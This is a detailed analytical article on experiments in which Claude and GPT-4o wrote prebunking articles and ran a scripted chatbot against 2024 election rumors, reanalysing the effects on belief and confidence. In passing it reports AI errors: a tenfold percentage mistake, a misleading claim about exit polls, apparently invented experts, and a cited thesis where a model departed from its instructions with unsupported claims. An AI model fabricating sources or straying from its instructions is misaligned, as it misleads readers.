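Neither Caltech nor Savat mentions whether users also supply an article promoting the rumor. If they don't, the tool gets less source material than Claude had in the experiment, and its articles may not match what voters later read as closely. The experiment also tested only five articles, so a new draft on another subject may not work as well.

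Linegar told Caltech that the team is also exploring shorter formats, including social media posts and videos. These might reach more people but would leave less room for the refutation, which in the voter-roll article is much longer than the false claim.

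## How was it tested, and how much did beliefs change?

The experiment had 4,293 participants, all registered voters from YouGov's panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. They completed the first survey between 7 and 14 August 2024, in this order:

1. They rated their belief in one of the five rumors from 0 to 10. They also rated their confidence that officials would accurately count three sets of ballots in the coming election: their own, those in their county and those across the country.
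2. They read either the prebunking article about that rumor or the placebo article about remote work.
3. They read the full-exposure article, an edited Breitbart piece promoting the rumor.
4. They answered the questions about the rumor and the ballots again.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a rumor and then to a prebunking or placebo article. The prebunk went to 2,165 people and the placebo to 2,128, with between 403 and 458 people in each of the ten combinations of rumor and article. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, so any later difference between them must come from the articles or from chance. Average belief in the rumors was nearly equal at the start, at 4.85 among prebunk readers and 4.89 among placebo readers.

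People who join survey panels are not a random sample of voters, so YouGov weighted the answers to make the sample match registered voters on age, gender, race, education, party and past votes. The weights ran from 0.1 to 6.0, so one participant's answers could count 60 times as much as another's. Weighting makes the averages more representative but somewhat less precise.

YouGov surveyed the same people again between 21 and 26 August, and 3,520 of them (82%) took part. The researchers describe this as one week later, but given the dates, the gap could have been 7 to 19 days. The return rate was similar in the prebunk group (82.4%) and the placebo group (81.5%), so there is no sign that the prebunk annoyed readers enough to make them refuse the second survey, which would have made the follow-up results misleading. Older people were more likely to return, and YouGov adjusted the weights to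 account for this.

Every participant read a Breitbart article, so the experiment can show how a prebunk changes people's reaction to a misleading article, but not how it affects people who never come across the rumor. It also cannot show how much the answers would have changed if people had read nothing and answered the same questions twice.

### What the researchers predicted

The researchers preregistered the study, which means that they publicly recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before they had the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only those that work. In their slides, Linegar and colleagues list two hypotheses:

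- People who read a prebunk about a rumor will believe that rumor less than the control group does.
- They will also be more confident than the control group that officials will accurately count their votes in the next election.

Both hypotheses compare prebunk readers with the placebo group. Neither predicts that belief will fall or confidence will rise from its level before the survey. They also don't cover differences between parties or between rumors. With so many subgroups, some are bound to differ by chance.

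The researchers report only minor departures from their preregistered plan. Where the plan conflicted with the questionnaires that accompanied it, they followed the questionnaires, which contained the exact wording of the questions about ballots, rumors and election facts.

The phrase "their votes" in the second hypothesis is ambiguous. The questionnaire asked about three sets of ballots, and the prebunks did not affect confidence in all three equally. The researchers emphasize the national count, where the effect was largest.

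### Belief right after reading

These are the average ratings of the assigned rumor:

| | Before reading | After reading both articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo group | 4.89 | 5.32 | +0.43 |
| Prebunking group | 4.85 | 4.78 | −0.07 |

Prebunk readers ended up only 0.07 points below where they had started, while the placebo group rose 0.43 points. The difference between these changes is the half point in the headline result, and the placebo group's rise accounts for 86% of it. Savat gives the same 0.43-point rise in WashU's announcement of the journal article.

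The researchers estimated a slightly larger treatment effect, −0.551, using a regression that covers 4,084 participants. The regression compares people who are similar in characteristics such as age, party, ideology and education. It also accounts for the fact that starting differences shrank, since a participant who started one point above a similar person ended only about 0.46 points above them. The simple subtraction assumes that a group that started 0.04 points lower would also have ended 0.04 points lower without the prebunk.

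The standard error of the estimate is 0.066, so the 95% confidence interval (about two standard errors in each direction) runs from −0.68 to −0.42. Luck is very unlikely to explain the result. The researchers also report that their results hold when they don't adjust for personal characteristics.

Half a point is a modest change on this scale. Before reading anything, Republicans rated their assigned rumor more than 4.5 points higher than Democrats did, so the prebunk's effect was about a ninth the size of that gap.

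The result looks similar if we count the people who rated the rumor above 5. Their share rose from 44.2% to 48.8% in the placebo group, while it fell from 44.6% to 43.3% among prebunk readers.

The placebo article may have made the measured effect smaller because, like the prebunking article, it ends with general advice about doubtful claims. If this advice made some placebo readers more skeptical of the Breitbart article, their belief rose less than it would have after an article about an unrelated topic such as cooking. The size of this reduction can't be determined, because everyone in the comparison group read the same placebo. However, including similar advice in both articles makes it more likely that the difference between the groups came from the facts about elections rather than from general advice about the news.

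The researchers' charts give a "standard deviation" of 0.09 for rumor belief in each group, but the figure can't be a standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically are from the average, so 0.09 would mean that nearly everyone gave the same rating, yet Republicans average above 7 and Democrats below 3.

The printed numbers appear to be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average and get smaller as groups get larger. For confidence in the national count, the researchers' tables show a variance of about 9 in the placebo group, so the standard deviation is about 3. Dividing 3 by the square root of 2,128 gives 0.065, and allowing for the survey weights raises this to about 0.08, which matches the number on the chart.

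The charts also give the effect on rumor belief as a Cohen's *d* of −0.23. The researchers seem to have calculated this by dividing the effect, about half a point, by the spread of people's changes in belief. That would make the spread a little over 2 points, while the beliefs themselves had a spread of about 3.5 if 0.09 is a standard error. Changes in belief varied less because most people gave similar answers both times. Dividing by the spread of beliefs would give a *d* of about −0.15. The choice affects comparisons with other studies, such as the test of YouTube videos in the EU.

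### Some articles persuaded more than others

The effect varied a good deal between the five rumors. The table shows the percentage of participants who rated each rumor above 5, before and right after reading.

| Rumor | Placebo group | Prebunking group | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter fraud | 47.8 → 52.0 | 43.9 → 42.9 | −5.2 points |
| Voter rolls | 42.1 → 52.2 | 44.2 → 45.4 | −8.9 points |
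| Hacking | 40.6 → 46.6 | 45.4 → 40.0 | −11.4 points |
| Blue shift | 46.9 → 48.0 | 44.3 → 46.1 | +0.7 points |
| Voting machines | 43.7 → 45.1 | 45.2 → 41.5 | −5.1 points |

The prebunk worked most clearly for the rumor about voter rolls. After reading an article about New Jersey voters aged 105 or over, the placebo group's average belief rose by 1.01 points, more than twice the overall average, while belief among people who had read the prebunk rose by only 0.05. This was also the rumor for which Claude's refutation best matched the article that followed.

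The results on hacking make it harder to conclude that a prebunk must closely match its article. The hacking prebunk matched its Breitbart article poorly, yet hacking has the largest difference in the table. Part of that difference is probably due to chance, because the prebunking group happened to start with 4.8 points more believers than the placebo group, and groups that start unusually high tend to drift back down. If we compare only the shares of believers after reading, the difference is 6.6 points, slightly less than the 6.8 points for voter rolls.

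The prebunk had no visible effect for the blue shift, but the Breitbart article hardly persuaded anyone in the placebo group, so there was almost no rise in belief to prevent. The article is a write-up of a radio interview in which the legal analyst Hans von Spakovsky repeatedly hedges. He objects to the strange vote counts only "if those reports are correct", and he says he has no evidence of misconduct. Participants may have found this less convincing than a list of precise figures.

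The value of a prebunk depends partly on how persuasive the misinformation is. A poor result may mean that the prebunk was weak, or that the misinformation wasn't persuasive enough to need one. The researchers cannot fully separate these explanations because they used only one prebunk and one Breitbart article for each rumor.

The results for voting machines only partly fit the pattern. The Breitbart article on Michigan's miscounted votes persuaded few people in the placebo group, but the share of believers among prebunk readers fell by 3.7 points. With just over 400 people in each group, differences of a few points between rumors are not very informative. For voter fraud, the regression estimate is −0.476 with a standard error of 0.124, so the true effect could plausibly be from about −0.7 to −0.2.

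### Did Republicans react against the prebunks?

In this experiment, backlash would mean that people who read the prebunk ended up believing the rumor more than those who read about remote work. Linegar and colleagues found the opposite in every party:

| Party | Placebo group | Prebunking group | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.60 → 3.30 | 2.67 → 2.82 | −0.55 |
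| Independents | 4.76 → 5.09 | 4.52 → 4.44 | −0.41 |
| Republicans | 7.26 → 7.51 | 7.28 → 6.99 | −0.54 |

The researchers report a p-value below 0.001 for each party, meaning that if the prebunks had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

The table also shows that the prebunks worked somewhat differently in each party. Democrats who had read one still believed the rumor slightly more after the Breitbart article, so the prebunks only limited the rise. Among Republicans, more than half of the effect was a fall in belief, from 7.28 to 6.99. Many of them had probably believed the rumor for years, so this is some support for the idea that inoculation can help people who already hold the false belief. But the fall was small, and the average Republican still considered the rumor more likely true than false.

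Articles from Breitbart, a right-wing site, raised average belief most among Democrats because their ratings had the most room to rise. A Democrat who goes from 1 to 2 adds as much to the average as a Republican who goes from 7 to 8, but still does not believe the rumor. If we count only ratings above 5 as belief, the articles had their largest effect on Republicans, whose share of believers in the placebo group rose from 75.8% to 81.6%. Among Republicans who had read the prebunk, the share fell from 75.7% to 73.5%.

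Backlash could still have occurred for a particular rumor within a particular party. In 13 of the 15 combinations of rumor and party, the share of believers changed more favorably with the prebunk than with the placebo, though sometimes by very little. One exception was Republicans assigned to the voter fraud rumor, for whom the difference was a negligible 0.2 points.

The other was Democrats assigned to the blue shift rumor. Their share of believers rose 4.5 points with the prebunk, from 22.9% to 27.4%, and fell 3.7 points with the placebo, from 30.7% to 27.0%. Since the two groups started far apart and ended almost identical, this looks more like an uneven starting point than a reaction against the prebunk.

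The experiment shows that the prebunks did not backfire among Republicans as a group. But it compares averages, so some individuals may have become more convinced of a rumor while a larger number became less convinced.

### Belief a week or more later

By the second survey, the treatment effect on rumor belief had shrunk to −0.167, or about 30% of its original size. The standard error was 0.071, which gives a confidence interval from −0.31 to −0.03. Some effect probably remained, but it may have been tiny. The corresponding *d* in the researchers' charts is −0.07.

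The averages for people who took both surveys explain why the effect shrank:

| | Before reading | At the follow-up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo group | 4.82 | 4.87 | +0.05 |
| Prebunking group | 4.80 | 4.70 | −0.10 |

The gap between the groups closed because belief in the rumor fell back in the placebo group. Nearly nine tenths of that group's 0.43-point rise had disappeared by the follow-up, although nobody in it had read a prebunk. Average belief among prebunk readers hardly changed, from 0.07 points below its starting level right after they read the articles to 0.10 points below at the follow-up.

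In their slides, Linegar and colleagues call prebunks "durably effective at reducing belief in specific rumors". This is defensible, because the difference between the groups was still statistically significant. But the prebunk had mostly prevented a rise in belief that would have gone away within a few weeks anyway.

Right after reading, the difference between the groups came almost entirely from the placebo group's higher belief. At the follow-up, about two thirds of the small difference that remained came from prebunk readers being slightly below their starting point. These differences are a tenth of a point or less, so the exact split could easily be due to chance.

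Preventing a temporary rise in belief can still be useful. Someone who believes a rumor for three days may repeat it to friends or decide not to vote. Voters in a campaign may also read many articles promoting the same rumor, and repeated temporary rises could add up to a permanent one. The experiment did not test this, since participants read only one such article.

The study also did not test whether people stayed resistant to misinformation. Participants read the Breitbart article right after the prebunk, in the same survey, and only answered questions at the follow-up. To test that, researchers would have to give people the prebunk, wait a week or more, and then show them the misleading article.

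Carey and colleagues had ethical concerns about showing people such articles, so the placebo group's recovery is reassuring. More than 2,000 people read an article without a prebunk, and on average they believed the rumor hardly any more at the follow-up than at the start.

The effect seems to have lasted better for some groups than for others, but the evidence is limited. At the follow-up, the difference between the prebunk and placebo groups was largest for the rumor about voter rolls. The share of prebunk readers who believed it was 4.6 points lower than before the experiment, while the share in the placebo group was 1.6 points higher. Placeholder dates are a simple explanation that people may remember more easily than general assurances about safeguards.

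Among independents, the share of believers was 5.1 points lower than at the start for those who read a prebunk and practically unchanged for those who read the placebo. Among Republicans, it was within about a point of its starting level in both groups. Democrats showed no lasting benefit on this measure, since their share of believers fell slightly more with the placebo. These shares only reflect changes that cross the midpoint, so they could miss a small effect.

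### Confidence in the count

The prebunks did less for confidence in elections than for belief in the rumors. Average confidence that officials would accurately count ballots across the country fell in both groups:

| | Before reading | After reading both articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo group | 6.62 | 6.25 | −0.37 |
| Prebunking group | 6.69 | 6.52 | −0.17 |

The prebunk prevented about half of the fall in confidence. The regression estimate of its effect is 0.189, with a standard error of 0.046, so the effect is small but clearly different from zero. The blue shift was an exception, as it was for rumor belief, because confidence fell about as much with the prebunk as without it.

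By the follow-up, the effect was gone. The estimate was 0.015 with a standard error of 0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. Once again, the placebo group had recovered unaided. The share of participants who rated their confidence above 5 changed as follows:

| | Before reading | Right after | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo group | 68.4% | 63.9% | 69.3% |
| Prebunking group | 69.0% | 66.2% | 69.5% |

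Both groups ended slightly more confident than they started. The misleading articles briefly lowered confidence, and the prebunks made the drop smaller.

The effect was even weaker on confidence in the county's count and in people's own ballots. Before weighting, confidence in the county's count fell by 0.41 points in the placebo group and 0.35 points among prebunk readers. After adjustment, the effect was 0.089 with a standard error of 0.047, just short of statistical significance. For people's own ballots, confidence fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 0.52 points with the placebo and 0.49 with the prebunk.

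The second hypothesis, read literally, predicts that prebunk readers will be more confident about their own votes, but that is where the prebunks helped least. The articles may have been too general. They describe audits, testing and observers but don't explain what happens to the reader's own ballot after it goes into the scanner or the mail.

It is also strange that people lost more confidence in the count of their own ballot than in the national count, since the articles were about places where most of them don't live. One possible reason is that they started out more confident in the count of their own ballot, at nearly 8 out of 10. Many had given it a 10, so their rating could only stay the same or fall. The study had no group that read nothing, so we can't know how much of the fall came from the Breitbart articles.

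Caltech wrote in its announcement that the effect on confidence "held across party lines", but the difference among Republicans was smaller and not statistically significant. Their confidence in the national count fell by 0.44 points with the placebo and by 0.33 with the prebunk, a difference of 0.11. In the slides, the p-value for Republicans is 0.133, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 13% of the time if the prebunk had no effect. For Democrats and independents, the differences were about 0.25 and statistically significant.

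But that does not show the prebunk worked less well on Republicans. Those who read it happened to start out 0.34 points more confident than those who read the placebo, and people who start higher tend to fall further. When the researchers adjusted for this and other differences in a regression, the estimated effect was 0.171 points for Democrats and 0.047 points *larger* for Republicans. The standard error of the difference between the two parties was 0.112, so the difference is too uncertain to show which party benefited more. There is no evidence of a backlash, but the evidence of a benefit is weaker for Republicans than for the sample as a whole.

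### From "increase" to "offset"

The claim in the February 2025 slides that prebunks "increase" confidence is true only by comparison with the placebo group. Voters trusted elections slightly less at the end of the survey than before. Researchers often use "increase" in this relative sense, but most other people would take it to mean that trust rose.

Linegar and colleagues were already more cautious at the end of those slides, where they concluded that the prebunks were only "temporarily effective" at raising confidence and that long-term confidence would need more work. When they revised the preprint later that year, they put "Protecting Confidence" in the title, which describes the results more accurately. They still wrote in the abstract that the prebunks had "increased confidence in election integrity across partisan lines".

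The journal abstract that WashU published uses the word "offset", which makes clear that confidence fell and that the prebunks made up for only part of the fall. The authors also specified that the finding is about the national count. They replaced the claim about partisan lines with "no evidence of partisan backlash", which the Republican results support much better.

They made a similar change to the claim about how long the effect on rumor belief lasted. The revised preprint described the effect as "persisting for at least one week", and the journal abstract adds that it was "attenuated" by then. The abstract still doesn't mention that the placebo group's belief had almost returned to normal by itself.

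## Can the articles be published without human review?

The method saves much labor only if experts don't have to review each article. According to the journal abstract that WashU published, once the team had finished the prompt, articles written with human feedback worked no better than those AI wrote alone. Linegar made a stronger claim in the Caltech announcement, that the purely AI-written articles were "just as effective". Caltech also said the system could produce articles on new rumors "without the need for further human review".

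The experiment gives good evidence that a prompt refined on one rumor can also produce useful articles about others, but much weaker evidence that those articles worked equally well. It did not test whether the articles were accurate enough to publish without human review.

### What the researchers compared

Human reviewers worked only on the voter fraud article, while the team was developing the prompt. The "human feedback" group therefore seems to be everyone assigned the voter fraud rumor, and the "only AI" group everyone assigned one of the other four. The obvious way to test human review would have been to randomly give each participant either a reviewed or an unreviewed article on the same rumor.

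The numbers fit this reading. The human feedback group has 834 people, about a fifth of the sample. In the preprint, the effect on rumor belief is −0.477 for that group and, in a separate analysis by rumor, −0.476 for the voter fraud rumor. Linegar and colleagues also explain there that they used effects "across rumors" to compare the two kinds of writing.

Linegar and colleagues say in their slides that they randomly assigned the two kinds of article. They did, but participants who got the reviewed article also got a different rumor and a different Breitbart article. Any of these three differences could explain a difference in how the two groups respond, or the lack of one.

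The misleading articles were more persuasive on the four rumors with AI-only prebunks than on voter fraud, the rumor with the reviewed prebunk. Among placebo readers who were otherwise similar and started with the same level of belief, those assigned one of the four rumors ended with belief 0.24 points higher than those assigned voter fraud. A prebunk can achieve more against a more persuasive article, so the AI-only prebunks could have matched the reviewed one even if they were somewhat worse.

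The researchers acknowledge that they did not preregister this comparison. Claude wrote even the human-reviewed article, so the study can't show whether Claude writes better or worse prebunks than an expert. Carey and colleagues wrote their own articles, but their participants didn't read a misleading article afterwards, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. Linegar and colleagues' second experiment can't answer the question either, because AI wrote the material for both the articles and the chatbot, as they point out.

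### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equally good"

Even if we ignore the difference in rumors, the comparison is imprecise. The table shows the estimated effect of each kind of prebunk compared with the placebo. A prebunk helps if its effect is negative for rumor belief or positive for confidence in the national count.

| Outcome | Human feedback | Only AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
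|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor belief, right after | −0.48 | −0.57 | −0.10 (−0.38 to +0.19) |
| Rumor belief, follow-up | about −0.27 | about −0.14 | +0.12 (−0.20 to +0.45) |
| National confidence, right after | +0.31 | +0.16 | −0.15 (−0.37 to +0.07) |
| National confidence, follow-up | +0.10 | −0.01 | −0.11 (−0.37 to +0.15) |

The two approximate figures follow from the overall follow-up effect of −0.167 and the relative sizes of the groups.

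None of the four differences is statistically significant, since each interval includes zero, but the intervals also include differences large enough to matter. Right after reading, the AI-only prebunks may have reduced belief by anywhere from 0.38 points more than the reviewed one to 0.19 points less. A shortfall of 0.19 points would be about 40% of the reviewed article's effect.

The other outcomes are less reassuring. At the follow-up, the interval for rumor belief is 0.65 points wide, nearly four times the effect that remained. Right after reading, the AI-only prebunks clearly raised confidence compared with the placebo, but only about half as much as the reviewed article did. The reviewed article also did better on three of the four outcomes. That could easily be chance, or something about the voter fraud rumor, but it is a poor basis for calling the two kinds of article equal.

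Medical researchers use a standard design, the non-inferiority trial, to show that a cheaper treatment is good enough. Before collecting data, they decide how much effectiveness they are willing to lose. The cheaper treatment passes only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss.

The experiment's results make it plausible that skipping human review loses as much as 0.19 points of the reviewed article's immediate effect. That is more than an election office should accept if its limit is a quarter of the effect (0.12 points). It is within a limit of half the effect (0.24 points), but only if we overlook the different rumors.

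A proper trial would compare reviewed and unreviewed articles on the same rumors, each followed by the same misleading text. It should cover many rumors, because four articles are weak evidence of how the next one will perform. It would also need a placebo group. Without one, the researchers couldn't tell whether two articles had similar results because both worked, because neither did, or because the misleading text was as unconvincing as the one on the blue shift. To compare AI and human authorship, they would have to add articles that people wrote without AI.

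Such a trial would have to be large. In the experiment, the standard error was 0.066 with about 4,100 people. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.12 points if the two versions are equal, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.043, which would take roughly 9,700 people in those two groups. Ruling out the loss of a quarter of the follow-up effect would take around 75,000 people. A trial of that size is unlikely, so researchers may never know precisely how much skipping review reduces the lasting effect.

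### A mistake that the reviewers missed

An article can persuade people and still be wrong. Participants rated their belief in a rumor, and few would have checked the figures in the prebunk.

The voter fraud article misstates a percentage. Claude wrote that a recount of 2.1 million ballots in Maricopa County found 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump, and that these changes were "a mere 0.0017%" of the total. The changes add up to 360 votes, which is about 0.017% of 2.1 million, so Claude's figure is ten times too small.

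The mistake doesn't weaken the argument, because 0.017% is still tiny. But an election office that published it would give people who already distrust the office a real error to point to. This is also the only article that people experienced in writing prebunks had reviewed and approved. Human review doesn't guarantee accuracy if reviewers concentrate on whether the article follows the method and reads well. If this article was the example in the prompt, as seems likely, the prompt contained the wrong percentage each time Claude wrote about another rumor.

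The AI-only article on hacking has a more serious problem. Claude wrote that large-scale manipulation would leave evidence such as "mismatches with exit polls and pre-election surveys". Polls are often wrong for ordinary reasons, and in 2020 they overstated Biden's lead by several points. A reader who accepted Claude's claim could mistake a normal polling error for a sign of fraud, which is the kind of mistake the article is meant to prevent. A reviewer who knew about elections would probably have cut the sentence and kept the point about audits.

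In the placebo article on remote work, Claude attributes a study of 50 cities to a "Dr. Michael Lofton" and quotes findings from a transportation expert called Aisha Patel. The team describes giving Claude only a prebunking article to imitate, with no sources on remote work, so Claude may have invented both people. This did no harm in a placebo, but an invented expert would be much harder to explain in an article defending an election.

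Newer models are less likely to get a percentage wrong, and a second model could check the arithmetic. But four unreviewed articles are far too few to show how often serious mistakes occur. If one draft in ten contained such a mistake, a batch of four would still have none about two times in three. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in a hundred, someone would have to check about 300 drafts and find no serious mistakes.

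### Deciding that a rumor is false

The prompt is written for false rumors. It includes an instruction to write a refutation but no guideline for an input article that turns out to be right. That was safe in the experiment because the researchers had chosen the rumors themselves. During a campaign, early reports of a problem at a polling place may be true, false or partly true. The first reports of Antrim County's miscount in 2020, for instance, were correct.

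Leaving this judgment to a model working from memory would be risky. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, in which ChatGPT 3.5 fact-checked 40 political headlines, half of them true. Participants saw the fact-checks without human correction. The model correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines, but of the 20 true ones, it labeled only 3 as true, 4 as false and 13 as uncertain.

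Current models are much better than ChatGPT 3.5, and Claude had official facts to work from in the prebunking experiment. The lopsided result is still relevant because that experiment included only false rumors, so it couldn't show what happens when someone asks the system to refute a true claim.

### Would readers discount an article that AI wrote?

An election office that uses these articles may want to disclose that AI wrote them, and in some places the law may require it. If the label made people dismiss the articles, much of the benefit could disappear.

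*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told a random third of participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told another third that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

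The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. With the AI label, the increase was 1.0 point smaller than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.9 smaller to 0.8 larger) and 0.1 points larger than with no label (from 1.7 smaller to 2.0 larger). Compared with no label, the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the messages' effect by more than about a fifth.

Older participants were an exception, as their support rose 3.1 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert. That could matter for election offices, since older Americans vote at higher rates.

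Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views. Voters who already distrust election officials may react differently to an official article written by an AI, and the word "expert" on the label may have helped. The researchers corrected factual errors in GPT-4o's messages before showing them to anyone, so the study tested AI-written text that people had checked.

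Labeling an article as AI-written does not make up for skipping human review. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether it was credited to a human or an AI. A disclaimer made no difference. Warning people beforehand about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting its claims afterwards did. If a prebunk contained an error, the error would probably influence readers despite the label, and the election office would have to issue a correction.

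### What is left for people to do

Savat reports that the researchers consider human experts essential for developing and refining the articles. They conclude in the journal abstract that the human effort for each rumor can be "substantially reduced", which is more cautious than Caltech's phrase about needing no further review.

The researchers also assume in their own prompt that someone checks the articles. In the background file, they tell Claude that "all factual information provided in prebunks is carefully verified", which has to include whatever Claude adds to the official facts.

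Experts in prebunking probably don't need to rework every draft to make it more persuasive, since the four AI-only articles in the experiment lowered belief by an average of about 0.57 points compared with the placebo. The facts still need checking, and an election official may do this better than a psychologist. The official would confirm that the rumor is false, trace each fact to a source, recalculate the percentages and delete any claim that isn't true locally. The articles are only a few hundred words long, so this should take much less time than writing one.

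## Does a chatbot do better than an article?

Linegar and colleagues tested a chatbot in a second experiment during the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign. It reduced belief in election rumors, but there was no sign that it did so better than an article, as they had predicted in their preregistration. A chatbot can answer questions and objections, but officials can't check its replies before voters read them, as they can with an article. That drawback might be worth accepting if a chatbot changed more minds.

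YouGov surveyed 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November, the day before the election. It surveyed 4,385 of them (81%) again between 11 and 15 November, when they knew that Donald Trump had won.

The researchers randomly assigned about 90% of participants to a chatbot and the rest to articles. They also assigned each person one of two topics, voter fraud or voter rolls, and either a prebunk or a placebo. Everyone then read two misleading articles on their topic. The voter fraud articles reported lawsuits alleging that enough noncitizens had registered in Arizona and Nevada to swing close races. The voter rolls articles were about dead people on New Mexico's lists and voters supposedly over 150 years old.

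### A chatbot that follows a script

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which had also written the prebunking articles, and it had three parts:

- The first part read the participant's message and judged whether it was an answer, a question, an objection or off topic. It also looked for frustration and for attempts to trick the chatbot into producing false or harmful text.
- The second part kept track of the script and decided whether to repeat a question, ask a follow-up or move on.
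- The third part wrote the reply, using the conversation so far, the text of the prebunking articles and CISA's facts about election security.

In the script, the chatbot first offered a refresher on claims of election fraud. It then presented the arguments of one article, asked for a reaction, and did the same with the other article. At the end, it asked whether the participant's view of the claims had changed. Participants could ask their own questions or skip the chatbot's questions.

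The researchers used a script so that everyone would get the same core information, whether from the chatbot or an article, but GPT-4o could also use its general knowledge to answer questions, so the match wasn't exact. An open conversation would have been harder to control. In *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a thesis with 25 participants, the model departed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so participants did not all get the same treatment.

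### What the prebunks changed

Linegar and colleagues combined the chatbot and the articles in their main analysis. The table shows the estimated effect of a prebunk compared with a placebo, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Outcome | Right after | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Rumor belief, assigned topic | −0.320 (0.054) | −0.200 (0.079) |
| Rumor belief, other topic | −0.480 (0.088) | −0.436 (0.139) |
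| National election confidence | +0.163 (0.039) | +0.077 (0.070) |

The immediate effect on the assigned topic was smaller than the half-point effect in August, but about 60% of it remained at the follow-up, compared with 30% in August.

One possible reason is that the prebunks did more to lower existing belief this time. After the misleading articles, belief rose by only 0.19 points in the placebo group and fell by 0.13 in the prebunk group. That fall accounts for about 40% of the effect. In August, nearly all of the effect came from the placebo group's rise, which had mostly disappeared by the follow-up.

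The immediate effect was almost the same for Democrats (−0.29), independents (−0.30) and Republicans (−0.31), so there was again no sign of backlash in any group. At the follow-up, all three estimates were still negative, but only the one for independents was statistically significant.

### Chatbot or article?

Only 624 people were in the article group, about half of them with a prebunk, compared with 4,808 in the chatbot group. The researchers mainly wanted precise results for the chatbot, and kept a small article group to detect any large difference between the formats. These are the immediate effects of each format, without survey weights:

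| Outcome | Chatbot | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Rumor belief, assigned topic | −0.27 (0.06) | −0.61 (0.16) |
| National election confidence | +0.16 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.10) |

The articles reduced rumor belief by more than twice as much as the chatbot, while only the chatbot raised confidence. Either difference could be due to chance. In a weighted regression that adjusts for starting belief, the articles' advantage on rumor belief was 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 points in favor of the articles to 0.04 points in favor of the chatbot.

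Right away, the articles may therefore have reduced belief much more than the chatbot or about as much, but the chatbot is unlikely to have done much better. At the follow-up, the interval was too wide to show which format worked better.

The chatbot ran on a separate site outside the survey, and about 31% of those assigned to it sent fewer than three messages. Linegar and colleagues still counted these people in the main results (an intent-to-treat analysis). If the chatbot had no effect on them, its effect on the others assigned to it would be about −0.4, which is closer to the articles' effect but still no larger.

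When the researchers left out people who barely engaged with either format, the combined effect on rumor belief grew from −0.320 to −0.463. This figure is less trustworthy because people chose whether to engage. In the chatbot group, 71% of people given the placebo sent at least three messages, compared with 67% of those given the prebunk. The gap was wider among Republicans, at 71% and 64%. Some people may have stopped because they disliked the prebunk, and leaving them out would make the prebunk look more effective.

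An election office would need to count the people who give up on a chatbot when judging how well it works, and would also have to pay for every conversation. Based on these results, an article is the better choice for countering a rumor, though the chatbot may be somewhat better at building confidence.

### Did the prebunks work on rumors they didn't cover?

The prebunks seem to have had a larger effect on the topic they didn't cover (−0.480) than on the one they did (−0.320), but the two numbers probably aren't on the same scale. Linegar and colleagues take the effect on the uncovered topic as evidence of broader resistance to election misinformation.

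The researchers describe both measures as ratings from 0 to 10. But in one of their regressions, a placebo participant's later belief in the rumor on the other topic is about 1.21 plus 0.893 times their earlier belief, and in their tables this group's average rose by 0.17 points. Both can be true only if the average started at about 9.8. That would mean almost everyone completely agreed with the rumor, whereas the average for the assigned topic was 4.7.

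The researchers most likely added two ratings together, so this measure runs from 0 to 20. If so, we need to halve the effects on the other topic to compare them with the rest, which gives −0.24 right after and −0.22 at the follow-up, compared with −0.32 and −0.20 for the assigned topic. In that case, most of the prebunks' effect carried over to rumors they didn't cover, but they weren't especially effective against those rumors.

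The immediate effect was somewhat larger on the assigned topic, perhaps because the misleading articles created a larger rise in belief for the prebunk to prevent. Prebunk readers' belief fell by about the same amount on both topics (after halving, 0.13 points on the assigned one and 0.15 on the other). The placebo group's belief rose by 0.18 points on the assigned topic, which they had just read two misleading articles about, and by 0.08 on the other.

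There are several possible reasons why the effect carried over:

- **Shared facts.** Both topics are about ineligible people voting. An explanation of how officials maintain registration lists is relevant to noncitizens as well as dead voters, so the other topic was not entirely uncovered.
- **Broader resistance.** People who have seen one claim refuted may become better at resisting different claims, which inoculation researchers call cross-protection.
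- **General suspicion.** People may have become warier of all election stories, including true ones.
- **Pleasing the researchers.** Participants could guess that the survey's authors considered these rumors false, and answer accordingly.

The last explanation is less likely to account for the whole result, because the effect was still there a week or more later. The experiment can't distinguish between the other three. To do that, the researchers could have asked about a less closely related rumor, such as hacked machines, and about real problems in election administration. People who had only learned facts about voter lists would be no more skeptical about hacking, while people who had become generally suspicious would also doubt the true reports.

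Conversations with AI may not teach a general skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that these conversations lowered belief in misinformation but did not lastingly improve people's ability to judge it for themselves.

### How Trump's victory obscured the effect on trust

Right after reading or chatting, Republicans who got a prebunk were 0.245 points more confident in the national count than those who got a placebo. This was the largest effect in any party and the only one that was statistically significant on its own. It is better evidence than the August experiment provided that prebunks can raise Republicans' confidence. As in August, the prebunks had no significant effect on people's confidence in their own ballots or their county's count.

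The follow-up is harder to interpret because supporters of the winning side tend to become more confident after an election that the count was accurate, which is known as the winner effect. Before the election, Republicans were 0.18 points less confident in the national count than similar Democrats who had started at the same level. After Trump won, they were 0.82 points more confident. That one-point swing is about six times the immediate effect of the prebunks.

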